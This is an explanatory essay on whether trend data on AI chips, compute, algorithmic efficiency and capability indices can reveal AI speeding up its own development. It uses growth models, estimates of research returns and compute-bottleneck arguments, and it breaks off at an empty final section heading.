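# How trend data could show that AI is speeding up its own development

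## The trends and the question asked of them

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build the next ones. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It remained a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 a modest version had become routine at the companies that develop the most capable models. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its Claude models write a large majority of the code that enters its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

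People use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses, which affects what counts as evidence for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it covers almost every technology. They define a much stronger condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Trend data bear most directly on a condition between these two, self-acceleration, in which AI improves faster than it would have without AI's help.

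The question became pressing in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI's help. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had roughly estimated that the feedback from AI to its own development was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Both findings could be right, since AI can speed up research a lot while progress still depends on more people and chips.

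### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Many quantities that researchers track in AI grow by multiplication. If something triples every year, it goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, and the yearly gains (2, then 6, then 18) keep getting bigger although the growth rate stays the same. On an ordinary chart, the curve gets steeper every year. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the same factor always moves the line up by the same distance, so the step from 1 to 3 is as tall as the step from 9 to 27, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line.

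Doubling time expresses the slope of that line as a duration. A quantity that multiplies by *g* each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months, so one that triples each year doubles about every 7.6 months for as long as the trend holds.

An exponential trend accelerates only when its doubling time shrinks, which bends its line on a logarithmic chart upwards. World population is a standard example. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives rounded figures of about 800 million people in 1760, 1.6 billion in 1900, 3.2 billion in 1960 and 6.4 billion in 2000, so successive doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. The paper attributes this to feedback, in which more people grew more food and also thought of better ways to grow it. If AI progress had the same kind of feedback, each step in capability would arrive sooner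 than the one before.

### Five series

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains many of the public series, tracks the price-performance of AI chips. For each quarter, it adds up the computing performance of the chips sold and divides by the money spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The unit is bit-operations per second per dollar, which allows comparison between chips that calculate at different levels of precision. Price-performance doubled about every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. The calculation uses peak performance from the chips' specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of that.

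Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates it for each model and plots the estimates against publication date, starting in 2010. It attributes most of the growth since then to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

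Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if this year's methods match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. One simple approach is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues use the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and estimate that the compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks at frontier models instead. It estimates how much extra compute improves capability, using families of Meta's Llama models in which each family shares one training recipe, and credits the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year, with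 a range from 1 to 50. AI's help with research ought to show most directly in this series, but the estimates are uncertain, and researchers have to infer efficiency from the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for how capable a model is. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell good models apart. Epoch therefore joins 41 of them into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

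1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, a model at 140 points should score 25% and a model at 150 points 72%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Capability and difficulty are measured in ECI points, a scale Epoch fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

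METR's time horizon is easy to understand because it is measured in the time tasks take human experts. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes an expert, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

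The two trends use different scales, which matters when judging acceleration. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic axis. The ECI has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, and analysts plot it on a linear axis. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index. A trend that is straight on one chart is therefore roughly straight on the other.

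*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no one can know whether either trend is a straight line in capability itself. The order of the models is fairly secure, but the size of the gaps between them depends on modelling choices. In the essay's example, if minutes of time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that led up to Opus 4.5. This is a problem for claims about acceleration, which are claims about the size of gaps. FLOP and dollars avoid the problem, but they measure the inputs to AI development, and the quantity of interest is its output.

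### Why a steeper line is not enough

Chip price-performance shows how a trend can steepen for ordinary reasons. Epoch found that it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Epoch attributes the change to buyers switching to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and price-performance has always risen in spurts like this.

Rising investment is the most obvious alternative to self-acceleration as an explanation for faster AI progress. Models get better when companies spend more on chips and hire more researchers, and Epoch estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. In Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more compute, money or human effort can make capability grow faster without changing whether improvements feed on themselves. In practice, investment and self-acceleration are harder to separate, because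 better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate economic feedback loop. It differs from AI doing research, but we can't tell the two apart from a capability trend.

A new method can have the same effect. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch, the leading ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Ho and colleagues describe the change as a notable algorithmic improvement, and human researchers can make such improvements unaided. But AI systems may help find the next one, in which case that method would itself be a product of self-acceleration. The date of a break in the trend therefore does not show what caused it.

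Sometimes a trend appears to change only because its measurement has. METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The mistake had therefore made the trend look too steep. Comparing series built in different ways is riskier still. An older Epoch AI study found that chip price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The newer figure is 1.7 years, but the difference may not be a speed-up, because the older study counted different operations on a different set of chips.

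The capability series also share some weaknesses. Benchmark designers write tests that can separate the current models, so the tests change as the models do. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests that this could have produced the apparent acceleration of 2024 in both the ECI and the time horizon, but does not show that it did. Even so, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, especially since Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the inputs to the ECI.

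Chance can also affect these trends, because some points on the charts rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises one case that rests on about 14. In March 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested, a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. A few lucky successes there would have made the same model look like a large advance.

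### The pace nobody observes

The size of self-acceleration is the actual rate of AI progress divided by the rate there would have been without help from AI. Researchers can try to measure the first rate, but they cannot measure the second, because each laboratory goes through 2026 only once and uses AI tools throughout. Any comparison of the two therefore depends on a judgement about how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic made such a comparison in August 2026, when it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

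Past progress is usually used as a substitute for the missing rate of progress without AI. METR's report on Anthropic compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The comparison could also understate AI's effect, because engineers already had AI coding tools for part of the baseline period.

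An experiment would be better, and METR has tried one on a small scale. In 2025 it found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR then began a new experiment to see how things were changing, but could not complete it because too many developers refused to work without AI, which left no proper comparison group (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Even a successful experiment would have measured only uplift, meaning how much more a person gets done with AI's help, and not how much faster the models improve as a result. Since individual programmers will not give up AI for a study, a company in a commercial race is very unlikely to give it up for a year.

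### What a straight line can hide

A trend can also stay straight while AI's help grows. Suppose a laboratory's researchers triple its algorithmic efficiency in one year without AI. By the next year the easy ideas are gone, and the same people working alone would only double it. But they now have AI assistants that multiply the year's gain by 1.5, so efficiency triples again. On a logarithmic chart, the two years form a straight line with a doubling time of 7.6 months. Without AI, the doubling time would have lengthened to 12 months in the second year. AI therefore made progress that year about 1.6 times as fast, but this speedup isn't visible in the chart.

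There is good reason to think that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors. A slowdown in hiring or in the supply of chips for experiments would also slow progress unless AI made up the difference. So concluding from an unbroken trend that AI is contributing nothing is the same mistake as crediting AI with all of a steep trend.

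Burtsev reaches this conclusion by a different argument. In his model, a feedback loop that has only just become strong enough to amplify itself does so very slowly at first, so it looks like ordinary progress. Rapid growth is therefore "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the loop is amplifying itself. He argues that the slope of a benchmark trend is not enough to tell. Doing so would require estimating, over several generations of models, how much each gain in capability raises research productivity and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

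## How AI help would change the slope of a trend

The two quantities that Burtsev wants estimated both appear in an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software, and much of the later debate uses the same form:

g = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

*S* is the software level, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually try to measure it with algorithmic efficiency. *g* is the growth rate of *S*, or the slope of its line on a logarithmic chart. *R* is research input, and θ is a constant that converts units of research into units of progress.

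The exponent λ describes how much the pace of progress rises when research input *R* rises at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling *R* doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling *R* raises the pace by only 41%, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a research team of constant size improves software at half its old rate once the software is four times better.

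The value of β determines how long a change in slope lasts. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind Epoch's article, points out that older growth theories are special cases of this equation. Paul Romer's 1990 model has λ = 1 and β = 0, so a research staff of constant size produces constant growth forever, and a single round of hiring steepens the trend permanently. If β is above zero, which fits the evidence that ideas get harder to find, a single round of hiring or a single improvement in AI tools changes the slope only temporarily.

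### Where the slope settles

Taking logarithms of both sides and asking how each term changes over time gives

growth rate of g = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × g.

Growing research input pushes the pace up, and the rising difficulty of ideas pulls it down. The pull gets stronger as *g* gets larger, so *g* stops changing when the two are equal:

g = (λ/β) × (growth rate of R).

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, written *r*. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input. The long-run slope depends on how fast research input *R* grows, not on its size or on the constant θ. If a very large laboratory stopped growing, its software trend would flatten.

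If a laboratory's research input triples every year and λ and β both equal 0.5, then *r* is 1, software also triples every year, and its doubling time is 7.6 months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both quantities triple every year. The value 0.5 is only illustrative, because a steady trend determines the ratio of the two exponents but not their individual values.

### A one-off boost

Suppose this laboratory adopts AI tools that quadruple its research input overnight and never improve after that. The pace doubles at once, since 4^0.5 is 2, and the doubling time drops to 3.8 months. But the researchers now use up the easier ideas faster, while research input grows no faster than before, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old one after one year and 1.2 times after two. Eventually the slope returns to its old value, with software four times better than it would have been, which puts the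 laboratory about fifteen months ahead of its old schedule. This change, called a level shift, moves the trend on a logarithmic chart to a higher line parallel to the old one.

How quickly the doubling time returns to its old value depends on λ multiplied by the growth rate of research input. In the example, half of the gap between the shortened doubling time and the old one closes every fifteen months. If λ and β were both 0.25, closing half the gap would take two and a half years. The steep stretch could therefore be short or long, and its length can't be predicted from the trend before the boost.

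AI tools spread gradually, which makes the steeper part of the trend harder to recognise. If AI quadruples research input over two years instead of overnight, input grows sixfold a year during that time instead of threefold. The trend's slope rises towards 1.6 times its old value and starts to fall back only when adoption is complete.

### Help that grows with the software

AI tools do get better, and they do so partly because software improves. The simplest way to include this is to write research input as

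R = H · S^φ,

where *H* is human researchers and every other input that comes from outside the loop, and φ is the percentage by which research input rises when software improves by 1%. Research input now grows at the rate of *H* plus φ times *g*. Putting that into the formula for the settled slope gives

g = (λ/β) × (growth rate of H) / (1 − k), where k = φλ/β.

If the feedback gain, *k*, is 0.5, an extra 1% of software growth leads to another 0.5% through better AI research, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so the slope doubles and stays there. A gain of 0.25 multiplies the slope by 1.33, a gain of 0.8 by 5, and a gain of 0.9 by 10. A small error in measuring the gain therefore changes the estimated slope much more when the gain is close to 1 than when it is low.

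A gain below 1 amplifies growth from outside but cannot replace it. If *H* stopped growing, the slope would fall towards zero. This is why Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs fixed when they define self-sustaining acceleration. By their definition, a laboratory with a gain of 0.5 has no self-sustaining acceleration, even though AI has doubled its pace.

### A gain of one or more

When *k* equals 1, AI gets better at finding ideas exactly as fast as the ideas get harder to find, so the pace rises for as long as *H* grows. When *k* is above 1, the pace rises even if *H* stays fixed, and the equation gives an infinite software level at a finite date.

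Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the fixed case with small numbers. It assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and it measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, so it takes two months. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third four and a half, and progress "fizzles". If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the second takes one and a half months and the third a little over one. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the last, so the toy model goes through infinitely many doublings in eight months. The dividing line between these outcomes is where each doubling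 needs twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to a gain of 1.

No real process reaches infinity. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits, so any acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve. Forethought sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

The table applies the three possibilities to the example laboratory. Each figure is the factor by which software improves during that year, and the feedback begins at the start of year 1.

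| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| One-off fourfold boost to research input | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Feedback with a gain of 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Feedback with a gain of 1 | 4.3 | 13 | 81 | 2,000 | no limit |

### Reading a steeper slope

On a logarithmic chart, the three possibilities look different in the long run. A one-off boost produces a level shift, a gain below 1 produces a slope change, and a gain of 1 or more produces curvature, meaning a line that keeps bending upwards. They are much harder to tell apart in the early years. If the example laboratory's software improved about 1.7 times as fast over the past twelve months as it used to, that would fit a one-off boost in its first year, a gain of 0.5 in its fourth year, or a gain of 1 about a year and a half after the feedback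 began.

The same difficulty arises with a doubled slope. If a one-off boost has just doubled the pace, in a year the pace will be 1.4 times what it was before the boost. If the pace has settled at double because the gain is 0.5, it will still be double in a year. With a gain of 1, it will be about 3.5 times the old pace. In principle, another year or two of data would distinguish these cases if the measurements were precise enough. But METR's finding of a nearly doubled pace at Anthropic is a ratio of two averages, which doesn't show how the pace will change next.

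An upward bend in the trend does not prove that the gain has reached 1 either. Even with a gain of 0.5, the trend bends upwards for several years because the slope takes time to reach its new value. The gain can also rise as AI takes over more kinds of research work. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the settled slope would go from 1.25 to 2 to 5 times the original. On a chart that would look like a runaway, but the gain would still be below 1, and the trend would flatten if outside inputs stopped growing.

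Slowing doublings can also be mistaken for slow progress. Forethought estimates that full automation would begin with a large jump in research input, because the chips that trained a model could run many copies of it. The doubling time of software might drop from about six months to one or two. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling in 30 days, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This would be a fizzle, since each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in ten months.

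### Estimates of the returns to research

If AI did all the research, and twice the efficiency meant twice as many AI researchers, φ would be 1 and the gain would equal *r*. That is why so much of the debate is about whether *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* today from human research, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much playing strength it adds. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests. Its estimate of *r* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but somewhat unlikely. For the US economy as a whole, estimates of *r* range from 0.25 to 0.32.

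For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years, which it compared with the number of researchers publishing in the field. The central estimates are all above 1:

| Software | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | compute needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | data needed for training |
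| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.1 | efficiency of the solver |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.5 | efficiency of the solver |

Each of these estimates rests on a single data point, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch gives more weight to the chess result. In the theory, the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, but the computer vision figure measures how efficiently a model trains. Author counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort, since the average researcher in a field may have become better or worse over the period.

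Forethought starts from the same estimates and first raises them, because efficiency leaves out much of what software research achieves. New methods let models do things no model could do before, and improvements made after training multiply those made in training. Forethought thinks each of these effects might double *r*, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers had growing computing power for experiments. Since 1 is near the middle of that lower range, a companion note from Forethought gives about even odds that software research alone would sustain an acceleration after full automation.

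The adjustments are judgements, and they are large compared with the differences between the estimates they start from. The upward adjustment also makes the result less relevant to a chart of algorithmic efficiency alone, which would show only part of the improvement that the higher *r* refers to.

AI could also create feedback loops outside software by designing better chips and, with robots, building more of them. According to the companion note, the returns of the loops add up, so progress could accelerate even if no single loop reaches 1. The note puts *r* for chip technology at around 4, which would make that loop stronger than software, though designing and manufacturing a chip takes far longer than changing an algorithm. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model that also includes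 the economic feedback loop. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced runaway growth within six years.

### The feedback gain in 2026

Those estimates apply to a future in which AI does all the research. For the present, when AI does some of the research, Cunningham and colleagues break the gain into three factors that laboratories could in principle measure.

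One factor is *r*, which they set at 1. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate, and research staff and experimental compute at leading laboratories have each been growing about threefold a year.

Another is how much capability rises when software improves. Across models, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The paper assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute.

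The remaining factor is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so the paper calculates how large the figure would have to be for the gain to reach 1, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

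The paper then roughly compares this threshold with what has happened. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In early 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic who answered a survey put their uplift at about four times. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required research effort to rise roughly tenfold. The paper considers even the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also measures only uplift, while research effort includes compute for experiments, which better coding tools do not supply.

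Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this that AI is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration, but their figures are consistent with a large effect on the slope. With *r* at 1, multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a feedback gain of about 0.6, which eventually multiplies the slope by 2.5. If the uplift was between 1.4 and 2 times, as technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey that the paper cites, the gain would be between 0.14 and 0.28, and the slope would rise by 16% to 39%. So without a self-sustaining acceleration, the slope could still change by an amount that is hard to see on a chart, or it could more than double.

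The conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the return over that stretch would already have reached the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on *r*. The paper also cites an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that software efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. If research input still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the gain about 1.2. But research input has probably been growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Dividing one growth rate by the other also gives *r* only while the trend is steady, and self-acceleration would make it unsteady.

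Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing factor, using spending. Under their assumptions, the percentage that an ECI point adds to research effort equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how far a better model can stand in for more copies of a weaker one. Estimates of that measure from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI to reach 15%. Laboratories don't publish that share, but it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which supports the view that the gain is below 1. The share may not stay low, given a hundredfold increase in six months.

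In a July research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The evidence favours a gain below 1 over the past two years, but it is much too weak to show how far below.

### Ceilings on the slope

The calculations so far treat φ as a constant, but it will fall if research comes to depend on something that AI can't supply. The most likely constraint is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments, and more AI researchers would have to share that compute.

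How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists describe substitution with a parameter ρ. When ρ is above zero, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below zero, the scarce input limits output. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. If both inputs have equal weight, the limit is 2^5, or 32.

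With a ceiling of this kind, any feedback produces only a level shift. Once AI labour is abundant, research input can grow only as fast as compute does, so the slope gradually returns to the rate that compute growth supports. The shift could still be large. In the example laboratory, a thirtyfold boost to research input would eventually make software thirty times better than it would otherwise have been, equal to about three years of ordinary progress.

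Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in the first model but complements in the second, which accounts for frontier experiments getting bigger as AI models do. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on what one thinks a useful experiment is.

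Forethought argues that limited compute constrains progress less than it seems to. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Forethought accepts that working around a shortage of compute would lower *r*.

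If ρ is zero, halfway between the two extremes, each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, replacing every researcher with AI that gets cheaper as software improves would give a φ of about a third. With an *r* of 1.4, the gain would be just under 0.5, so the slope would nearly double but there would be no runaway. The gain would be larger if the AI researchers improved in quality as well as growing in number.

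AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times more efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient. Making it a hundred times more efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that stage can raise it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a steep stretch in the trend that ends unless AI starts to improve the other stage too. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new model designs.

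One small experiment fits this picture. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human effort cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. In terms of the growth equation, the agents ran out of easy ideas much sooner than the humans. The experiment covered one narrow task that people had already worked on intensively, and the curve for the agents comes from a single run.

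Finally, better algorithms may be useful only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which algorithms beyond a certain quality add nothing until training compute catches up. In that case, if training compute grew fivefold a year, capability could grow at most 25-fold a year, however many good ideas AI produced. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies were paying for large runs. A laboratory that could not get more chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work without them.

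## Separating AI's contribution from rising investment

If companies buy more chips, their models improve faster whether or not AI helps with the research. Anyone looking for self-acceleration in a capability trend therefore has to subtract the effect of investment first. Economists make a similar correction with growth accounting. In the 1950s Robert Solow measured the growth of the American economy, subtracted the part that extra workers and machines could explain, and credited the remainder, called the residual, to better technology.

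Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually come from the same kind of subtraction, with training compute in place of workers and machines.

### Subtracting training compute

The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses 10 units of compute to train a model and its methods are three times as efficient as before, the model has 30 units of effective compute and should be as capable as a model trained on 30 units with the old methods.

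Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, gives similar figures of about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models and two- to sixfold for efficiency. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. Now suppose it grows 45-fold in a later year, while training compute still grows fivefold. Dividing 45 by 5 leaves a ninefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is two years of progress at the earlier rate. The logarithmic growth rate of efficiency has doubled, so its doubling time has fallen from 7.6 months to 3.8.

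The capability trend would change much less. The logarithmic growth rate of effective compute would rise by only 41%, because the contribution from training compute stays the same. If each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, the index would gain 25 points a year instead of 18.

The subtraction works only if the figure for training compute is right. If training compute had actually grown 15-fold in the fast year, the residual would still be 3, and only spending would have changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, the period when AI's help should have begun to matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, adds that there is too little public data on compute for post-training, the later stage in which models learn skills such as step-by-step reasoning. If a company put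 far more compute into post-training and outside analysts missed it, they would attribute the resulting gains to better algorithms.

### What else raises the residual

A doubled residual is consistent with strong help from AI. But the residual includes the effects of everything except training compute, so it also rises when a company hires more researchers, gives them more compute for experiments, buys better data or adopts a new method. In the example, efficiency grew ninefold, while at the old pace it would have grown threefold, which leaves a factor of 3 to explain.

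To see how much hiring and experiments could account for, we combine them into one figure for research input. Cunningham and colleagues average the inputs' growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending. Suppose salaries take a third of that spending, roughly their share of the cost of training models, and experiment compute takes the rest. If the returns to research are 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows as fast as research input. In the table, staff and experiment compute both used to triple each year, and they grow faster in the fast year. The figures for data and method are also illustrative.

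| Cause | Change in the fast year | Effect on the year's efficiency growth | Factor still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 3.0 |
| More researchers | Staff grow fourfold instead of threefold | × 1.10 | 2.7 |
| More experiment compute | Grows fivefold instead of threefold | × 1.41 | 1.9 |
| Better data | Training needs a quarter less compute | × 1.33 | 1.5 |
| A new method | Efficiency improves by an extra half | × 1.5 | 1.0 |

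These changes leave nothing to attribute to AI, and none of them is unrealistic. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which would more than cover the factor of 3. An online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the larger-scale use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute costs. That would be an example of a new method raising the residual.

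Timing helps somewhat in telling these causes apart. The table credits hiring and experiment compute with their long-run effect, but when a research input starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes years to respond fully. If λ and β are both 0.5, as in the previous section's example laboratory, the faster growth in staff and experiment compute would raise efficiency growth only from 3 to about 3.3 in the first year. A sudden doubling of the residual therefore points to something that arrived all at once, such as a new method, a new source of data, a very large delivery of chips or AI tools that researchers adopted quickly.

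The table also leaves out AI's part in improving data and methods. AI models now write and filter some of the data that later models learn from, and they may help to find new methods. Subtracting all improvements in data would therefore also subtract some of AI's contribution, so the remainder is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that contribution.

A company can also ask its own staff where an improvement came from. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, brought more than eight months of progress in two. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, although outside reviewers received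 more information. The essay names larger training compute as another likely factor. Even for one model, then, the explanation depends on information the public can't check.

### Research spending and staff in 2026

Public data on the real inputs are too coarse to fill in the table. Cunningham and colleagues collected what was available by September 2026. Total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but these counts include people who do no research. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but that is a poor guide to how many chips any one laboratory uses for experiments. Epoch researchers have estimated spending on research compute from several companies' public filings, but these estimates don't yet cover enough years to show a trend.

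Total research spending would be a useful series if companies published it, but it would need adjusting for prices. The price of computing falls quickly while salaries do not, and no existing price index fits that combination. If a laboratory triples its spending in a year when computing gets cheaper, its research input more than triples.

For AI's own labour, the closest thing to spending data is the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models, which rose a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of 2026. Weighting inputs by spending would therefore treat AI labour as negligible at that point, which probably understates its contribution. The method assumes that a company already buys about the right amount of each input, and such a rapid rise suggests that OpenAI had been buying far too little AI labour.

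### How precisely anyone can measure the residual

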